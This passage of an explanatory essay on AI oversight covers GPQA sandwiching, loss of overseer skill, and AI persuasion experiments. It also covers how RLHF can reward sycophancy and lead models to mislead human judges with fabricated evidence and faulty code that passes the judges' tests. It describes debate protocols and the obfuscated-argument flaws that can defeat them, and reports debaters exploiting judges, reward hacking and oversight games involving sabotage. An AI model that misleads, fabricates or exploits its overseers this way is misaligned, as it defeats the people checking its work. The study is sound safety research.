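Whether work is too hard to judge also depends on who is judging it. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists. Experts in the relevant field answered about 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields got about 34%, although they had free use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

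This test resembles checking scientific work more than doing it, because the right answer was on the page and the non-experts only had to recognise it. Their difficulty suggests that a clever overseer with a search engine is a poor substitute for one who knows the field.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that the strongest version of GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark appeared and that the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%, though it cautions that the two scores are not perfectly comparable. GPQA also consists of short questions with known answers, so a model can score high on it and still do the poor research that Kirgis and colleagues saw.

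In 2023, with the model at 39%, between the non-experts and the experts, GPQA suited an experiment that researchers call sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra, later one of METR's three investigators, had proposed it in 2021. Non-experts answer questions with a model's help, and researchers compare their answers with those of experts, whom the non-experts cannot consult. If the non-experts score U alone and A with help, and the experts score E, the help has closed this share of the gap:

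share closed = (A − U) ÷ (E − U)

If help had raised the non-experts from 34% to 55%, it would have closed 21 of the 31 points between them and the experts, or 68%. The gap between non-experts and experts stands in for a future gap between people and models, when nobody can mark the answers. A method of supervision that works when the overseers know less than the experts may also work when they know less than the model. In an encouraging early trial by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who talked to an unreliable model answered better than the model did alone and better than they did without it.

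This arithmetic breaks down once the model is better than the experts. A non-expert who copied a model that scores 94% would close 194% of the gap without judging anything. To learn whether she can supervise the model, researchers have to check whether she rejects its answers to the 6% of questions it gets wrong. For that they need an answer key more reliable than the model. They can recreate the earlier setup by using weaker models or by hiding information from the judge, as experiments on debate do, but then they have to assume that the result carries over to stronger systems.

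### Overseers who lose the skill

The gap can also widen because the overseer gets worse. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice at running the plant, yet has to run it when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Bainbridge also observed that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, experience their successors would not have.

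The World Economic Forum's article applies the same argument to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI. She may gradually lose her sense of what a contract has left out, and omissions are the faults that careful reading is least likely to expose. This is plausible, but it is an argument by analogy.

Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiments offer firmer evidence. Several dozen programmers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and a randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a test on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, against 67% for the others, a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is much of what an overseer of AI-written code has to do. The assistant also did not make people significantly faster at the tasks on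 average.

Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who handed over the work. But they were not randomly assigned to use it in these ways, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The experiments also covered a single short period of learning. They show that people can fail to acquire a skill while AI does the work, which bears more on the next generation of operators Bainbridge discussed than on her experienced ones.

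The evidence about experienced staff is mostly testimony. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher said that staff now have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output, whereas a model generation or so earlier, people were still reading the code. These remarks may reflect a heavy workload as much as lost skill.

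Losing a skill does the most damage where people need experience of doing the work to judge it. A mathematician who can no longer prove theorems can still check a formal proof with Lean. But the reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment relied on months of their own research, and if young researchers hand that work to agents, there will be fewer such reviewers in ten years.

### Where the premise holds

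Premise 2 fails for formal mathematics and for any other work where people can agree on a short statement of success and let a program check the rest. In such work, a large difference in ability between the judge and whoever did the work hardly matters, so the people who certified the Riemann proof did not need to be better mathematicians than Claude.

Leading specialists can still judge the research that AI systems produce in their own field, though each paper takes them days. Officials and managers from outside the field often can't, and they may already be judging work they could not have done.

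The case for the premise is strongest for long-range plans. The difficulty is not unique to AI, since nobody could verify a ten-year plan by human economists either. But a government could show that plan to other economists capable of writing a rival one, and their disagreements would reveal some of its omissions. This check would work much less well if the planner were far better than all of them. The results from METR and from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems have not reached that point in work that depends on judgement, so here the premise is mainly a forecast.

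Much practical work is only partly checkable. Engineers can recalculate the height of the embankments in the flood plan and test the river forecasts against past floods. They have no comparable test for the decision to leave two villages as they are, which depends on decades of weather and on how much risk is fair to the people who live there. This decision is also where training on approval is most likely to reward advice that merely sounds right.

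## AI systems that influence the people who decide

Whether to leave two villages undefended is a matter of judgement, and the official will decide after reading what the AI adviser wrote. Premise 3 is that AI systems shape the judgement of the people who check them. In one sense this is trivially true, since any useful advice changes somebody's mind. The influence threatens oversight only if it can lead a checker to approve work she would otherwise have rightly rejected.

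### Informing, persuading and manipulating

An AI adviser informs an official when it gives her true and relevant facts and leaves the conclusion to her. It persuades her when it moves her towards a particular belief or choice, which it may do by giving good reasons. It manipulates her when it bypasses her judgement, for example with a false claim or an invented deadline. As a rough test, a method is manipulative if it would stop working once she could see exactly what the adviser was doing.

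*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) divides illegitimate persuasion into distortion and coercion. Distortion covers fabrication, which introduces evidence with no basis in the record, and misrepresentation, which twists evidence in the record. Coercion includes threats, impersonating an authority and pressing people to change their beliefs.

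An AI adviser can influence an official in several ways. The most visible is recommending a plan, which the official can argue with. The adviser may also choose what she sees, such as which of 400 letters from residents go into a summary. Or it may draft the options she chooses from. If all three plans it drafts leave the villages undefended, the villages will flood whichever plan she chooses.

Most experiments on AI persuasion concern advice, but there is some evidence about the other routes. In *The search engine manipulation effect*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) found that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, often without their noticing the bias. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that a writing assistant with a built-in slant changed both what people wrote and the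 opinions they reported afterwards.

Informing is hard to distinguish from manipulating when a summary is accurate but incomplete. Suppose the adviser correctly reports that the villages have flooded once in forty years, that walls would cost more than the houses are worth, and that most residents who answered a survey accept the plan. It leaves out that the only road out of one village floods two hours before the houses do, and the official would have refused the plan if she had known this.

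The summary misleads her even though each sentence in it informs her. If a human adviser had left out the road to get her signature, most people would call it manipulation. The AI adviser may have had no such aim, since training on officials' approval could have produced the same short, calm summary. The effect on the villagers is the same either way, so for oversight it is more useful to ask whether the missing fact would have changed the decision than to ask what the adviser intended.

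### Contests with expert persuaders

The best evidence on advice comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people recruited online held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers measured each effect against a chat about a neutral topic.

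The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
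| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

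The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude by about 21 pence.

These models therefore surpass skilled people at influencing at least some decisions, namely opinions on policy and small donations after a short text conversation. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, they did not know their persuaders, and little depended on what they chose. Human persuaders might also have an advantage in face-to-face meetings. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

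AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across conditions, the average number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect.

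Participants were poor judges of those claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated with how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up. An overseer could check the claims, but that would use up audit capacity. At five minutes per claim, she would need about three hours to check what an AI adviser told her in 14 minutes.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a model persuasive in an earlier set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Size helped modestly, with a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Tailoring arguments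 to the individual added less than one point.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one, so a persuasive adviser doesn't have to come from a leading laboratory.

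About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Lying does not seem to explain why the models succeeded. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, and the errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. If so, developers might be able to make persuasive models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and in the 2026 experiments some models were already more accurate than the human persuaders. But this would not solve the problem of the missing road, because these accuracy measures cover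 only the claims a model makes.

### When training rewards seeming right

The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade. Training on human approval could have a similar effect without such instructions, because raters can reward only what looks right to them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer changes as follows:

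new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly training favours answers with a high reward. Suppose agreeing with a mistaken user earns one point more than correcting him. At β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed half the time would agree 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to 2.7% at β = 1, so knowledge that the user's opinion doesn't easily sway gives some protection.

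The raters who score a model's answers can reward it for agreeing with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

Flattery is fairly easy to notice once people look for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models on human approval also makes their wrong answers harder to catch. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students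 who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training, and both earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
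| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs became hardly any more correct. With the reward model built for the task, the readers did worse than chance. The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the judges' own tests.

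Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would do this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories at all. On those examples, the language model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the language model could improve its score only by sounding right.

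When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. However, they tested only one of the three setups, did not repeat the part with human judges, and changed several things at once. When they reintroduced the cuts and kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges often have no time to check a long text.

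The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would normally give the model and the reward model the relevant material. It is better evidence about training on work that the raters cannot check, which happened by accident in the experiment but would become common under premise 2.

Wei and colleagues found a clearer effect when they rewarded persuasion directly. They trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with another AI model as the juror, and based the reward on how far the juror's stated probability of conviction rose. Against a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so asking a model whether its claims are true may not help much. Their best remedy combined guidance on legitimate strategies, a few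 honest examples and a penalty for dishonesty.

However, an AI model played the juror, so no person was being persuaded, and the same model counted the fabrications. People may respond differently, since instructing the model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive in the 2025 experiments.

### Automation bias and the law

An AI adviser may influence people without arguing, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main set.

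When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. They could see the X-ray throughout, and nobody argued for the wrong grade. The groups were small, but the radiologists were working in their own field.

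In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Such policies then fail to protect anyone and also do harm, because an agency can use the presence of a human overseer to justify a flawed system and blame the overseer when it fails.

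Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. In the river district, the council would have to test whether officials can spot bad plans before citing an official's signature as a safeguard.

The district may still be safer with her than without her. Even the least experienced radiologists rejected some wrong suggestions, and a legal duty can force an organisation to give overseers training and authority. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign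 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This answers part of Green's criticism. But people who know about a bias can still be swayed by it, and Article 14 does not itself require anyone to show by experiment that overseers catch errors. The article also applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which may not include a planning tool like the flood adviser.

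These duties also do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety rules.

### Protecting the overseer's judgement

Influence can also correct mistakes. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered their reasons with specific evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated more than 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

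An AI adviser could also correct an official who overestimates a danger because she remembers one terrible flood. But this helps only if the adviser is right, and the official's job is to catch the cases where it is wrong. Later research found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in a 2026 paper.

Another reply is that officials and institutions are harder to sway than people taking an online survey, which is plausible but only partly tested. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so knowledge helped only a little. The radiologist study shows that experts can follow bad suggestions, though they worked alone, without colleagues to challenge them. Neither study tested an institution in which several people review the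 evidence and decisions take months.

Taking more time over a decision may protect an official from an AI adviser's influence, because the effect of a single conversation fades. This is little help when the decision is due within days. It may also not help an official who consults the adviser every day, since Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

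Overseers can also form their own view before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing people the AI's explanations did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that busy staff might avoid them. Participants judged the nutritional content of meals, which is far from the kind of decision the official faces. Researchers have tested rival advisers mainly through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

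Another option is to limit the length and speed of the adviser's responses, since such a limit removed AI's lead over the coached debaters. The official would have fewer claims to check and more time to think about each. However, a shorter summary must leave more out, so the limit could make the adviser more likely to omit a decisive fact.

Making up her mind first has a similar weakness. If the official bases her first view on the adviser's summary, she still won't know about the road. She needs some evidence that the adviser didn't select, such as the original flood records or a conversation with someone who lives in the village.

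## AI systems that help people judge other AI systems

A second AI system could tell the official about the road. If developers rewarded it for finding faults in the first adviser's plan, it would search for whatever the summary had left out, and she would only have to check the fault it named. Researchers call methods like this scalable oversight, and they aim to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. Debate is the most developed of these methods.

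### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training over many rounds makes both better at winning.

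Suppose an official asks two AI systems whether the river district can safely leave its two villages without flood defenses. One, the defender, answers yes, because residents would have six hours' warning and could drive out. The other, the critic, answers no, because the only road out of one village floods before the houses do. The defender replies that the council raised that road in 2019. The critic answers that the work stopped short of the bridge, where the road is lowest, and cites the contractor's completion record. The defender has no reply. The official opens the record, finds that the critic is right and sends the plan back.

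She has not checked the rainfall model, the costs or the other village. But the critic could have attacked any part of the case, and the defender could have given any answer it had, so the defender's loss on this one point counts against the whole plan. Irving and colleagues keep debates short by making a debater lose if it abandons its line of argument. In their holiday example, a system that first recommends Alaska can't switch to Hawaii after hearing the case for Bali. The judge therefore has to follow only one line of argument, though the subject may contain thousands.

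*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about a large change to a program. By the end, the two AI systems disagree only about which version of a software library the live system uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim and treat as a question for experiments. The judge also needs some evidence that neither debater can forge. If the critic could have written the completion record, the official would have learned nothing by opening it.

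The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. A simple program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two systems argued for different digits and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the program was right 88.9% of the time. Neither system could lie about a pixel, so this was an easy test of whether debate favors honesty.

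### The 2018 theorem and its assumptions

Most recommendations imply that no better plan exists. Debate can test that claim, because the opponent can win by naming a better plan. If the opponent is as capable as the planner and has a strong incentive to find one, but cannot, the judge has some reason to think that none exists.

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to quick calculations can reach the right verdict on any question in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE includes every NP problem and, most computer scientists think, many that are far harder.

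One example is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500, and the judge has no time to count. The debater must also state how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The judge checks that the two figures add up to 78,500. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater then divides that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about twenty rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

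The theorem makes demanding assumptions. Both debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning argument, and the judge carries out every check perfectly. In the prime example, the honest opponent must know the true count in every range. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework may require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. Irving and colleagues themselves describe the result as an analogy and worry that people may believe whatever they already wanted to hear.

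People make mistakes even with simple checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a review in which a person accepts a claim only after it passes a series of small checks, and rejects it as soon as one fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim may survive ten checks only about 60% of the time. An official can therefore reject a good plan after a long debate because of a single mistake, such as misreading a map.

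### Flaws that neither side can find

A more serious problem arises when the honest debater can tell that an argument is wrong but not where. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) describes this as the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the dishonest side builds a long, complicated argument and the honest side has no short rebuttal.

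Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with another question about primes. In their example, a number with several hundred digits is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but it has to choose one to challenge and will almost certainly choose wrongly.

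A judge who could run the quick test would not need a debate here, but many practical questions have no such test. A flood plan might rest on several thousand estimates of soil, rainfall and river flow. The critic might see clearly from its own forecast that the total is too low, but under the original rules it would lose if it couldn't name the estimate that made it so. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, arguments like this arose naturally in earlier experiments, so developers can't assume that only a very cunning system would produce them.

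The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could judge at any point. For the program in the earlier example, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The honest side then needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against a much more powerful opponent, but having to write out the whole argument makes the debate much less efficient.

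Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps the narrowing but changes what the honest opponent has to do:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how probable it thinks each subclaim is. It does not have to find the flaw.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's figure for it is too high, too low or about right.
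4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a point that a person can judge directly.

The prover gains when it correctly says whether the estimator's probability for a subclaim is too high or too low, in proportion to the size of the error, and loses when it gets the direction wrong. Suppose that one of four subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 75% is too low, and a person then judges the subclaim. Three times in four the subclaim is true and the prover gains 25 points. Once in four it is false and the prover loses 75. On average the prover gains nothing, so it no longer profits from hiding a flaw that neither side can locate.

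Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can withstand any dishonest prover. An honest prover can also win reliably, but only if it can answer every subclaim in its own argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only limited doubt about the whole.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong for the majority to change. If each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most four times that, or 20%. By contrast, if an argument has a hundred steps and any one error makes it fail, a 1% chance of error in each step could, in the worst case, make failure certain.

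When the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. This is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but it limits what debate can approve. For example, the protocol might reject a sound case for the flood plan because it depended on a long calculation, but could accept an equally sound one that drew on many independent records. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so the prover can split its argument into only a few parts at a time.

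The proof is recent, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier preprint defined stability. The theorem also takes human judgement at the last step as the standard of truth. If people reliably misjudge a kind of question, the debaters will learn to steer the debate towards questions of that kind.

### Trials with hidden evidence

The early trials gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story. The debaters could quote the story, which the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76%, compared with 48% without one.

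Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This qualifies the worry about persuasive AI systems, since persuasion may help a judge if both sides are good at it. But when judges in the same study had a single adviser, they agreed with it more often and were right less often as it grew stronger.

An earlier experiment on the same set of questions found no benefit from debate. Arnesen and colleagues report that a later team did find a benefit and attributed it to longer debates, to judges being able to ask questions, and to judges not seeing the story at all. In the earlier experiment, judges had a short time to read the story.

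Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to simulate a debater's superior ability, but it may be misleading. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence supplies the missing evidence, and the judge needs little skill to recognise it. This differs from the problem facing someone who can see a whole flood plan and still can't tell whether it is sound.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended tests of debate to mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images, with weaker models as judges. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate was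 not consistently better than having the judges answer the question themselves.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. In the study, weaker models marked a stronger model's answers as right or wrong on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The stronger model argued for its own answer and a critic then agreed or disagreed, so neither had to defend a position it would not have chosen.

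The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher than without it on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected hardly any more right ones. Accepting fewer wrong answers matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

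In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It had little to contribute because it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also became much less likely to check anything for themselves after a critic raised an objection, which they treated as testimony. People did something similar in the mammography experiment. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether such a critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge verifies its claims, before relying on it.

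They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. This doesn't fit well with the theory of debate, which attributes most of the benefit to repeated narrowing. However, short problems may need less narrowing, and the experiment did not test whether rebuttals help during training. Still, an organisation that wants help today might reasonably start with one good critic rather than a full debate.

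The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The experiment also used only answers that a computer could mark. This was necessary to measure the judges, but it leaves open what happens with work that needs judgement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes another arrangement, in which the systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that a weak judge can verify.

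### Human judges with beliefs of their own

The official probably starts out believing that the adviser is usually right, because otherwise the district would not have bought it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position, telling them that a model was usually but not always correct.

In the first study, 192 people answered hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, but gave no advantage overall. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with the model's guidance on how to check them. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

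Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the encouraging sandwiching trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model. That strategy can score higher than either the people or the model alone without anyone evaluating an argument, but it stops working once the model knows everything the people know.

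The newest human trial has more encouraging results for debate itself. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people, on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. The researchers had about half the judges start with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

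| What the human judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with several judges' votes weighted and combined | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly did better than a single adviser, but the size of the gain is less certain than it looks. People chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The debate group started well below that, so some of its improvement could come from people who abandoned a wrong belief and then guessed. After the debate, the group was still wrong more than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carries over to related questions, but chance could easily explain that result. The weighted votes are the most promising, and a council could combine several officials'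 judgements without new technology.

Weaker models gained much less as judges than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. These results are a reason to test cheap models on the task before replacing human judges with them. They do not establish that people are better judges, because models that start near 85% have less room to improve than people who start near 41%.

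Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended.

These are research results, and it is much less clear whether any leading laboratory relies on debate for the models it sells. In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues described human labels and AI ratings as the usual source of rewards for work that a computer cannot mark, and debate as a possible alternative. A laboratory could be using debate without saying so, but debate should count as a safeguard on a released model only if the developer documents its use.

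### Chains of overseers

A critic or a debate may help an official judge a system somewhat more capable than she is. If the system is far more capable, she might use a chain of systems. She checks a modest one until she trusts it, that system judges a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the system she wants to use. Each overseer then faces only a small capability gap, but with each step the judgement depends less directly on her own checks.

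Iterated amplification and debate are older ideas with a similar structure. Iterated amplification answers a hard question by combining answers to easier ones, trains a system to give the combined answer directly, then repeats the process with harder questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats it as closely related to debate, since both extend human judgement by breaking a problem down and automating parts of the work.

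Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers outperforms the weaker model. In a 2023 experiment at OpenAI, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and the trained GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The weak labels seem to have drawn out abilities that GPT-4 already had. This is hopeful, but the strong model could also learn to copy the weak one's mistakes.

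In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often a chain would succeed. They had up to 14 models play four games in pairs, with one model as overseer and the other trying to defeat the oversight. In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were its opponents. The other games tested whether an overseer could identify a hidden opponent in a group, find sabotage in a program, and contain an AI system in a simulated crisis.

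The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rate players. If the overseer's score in a game is G and the overseen system's is H, the overseer's chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

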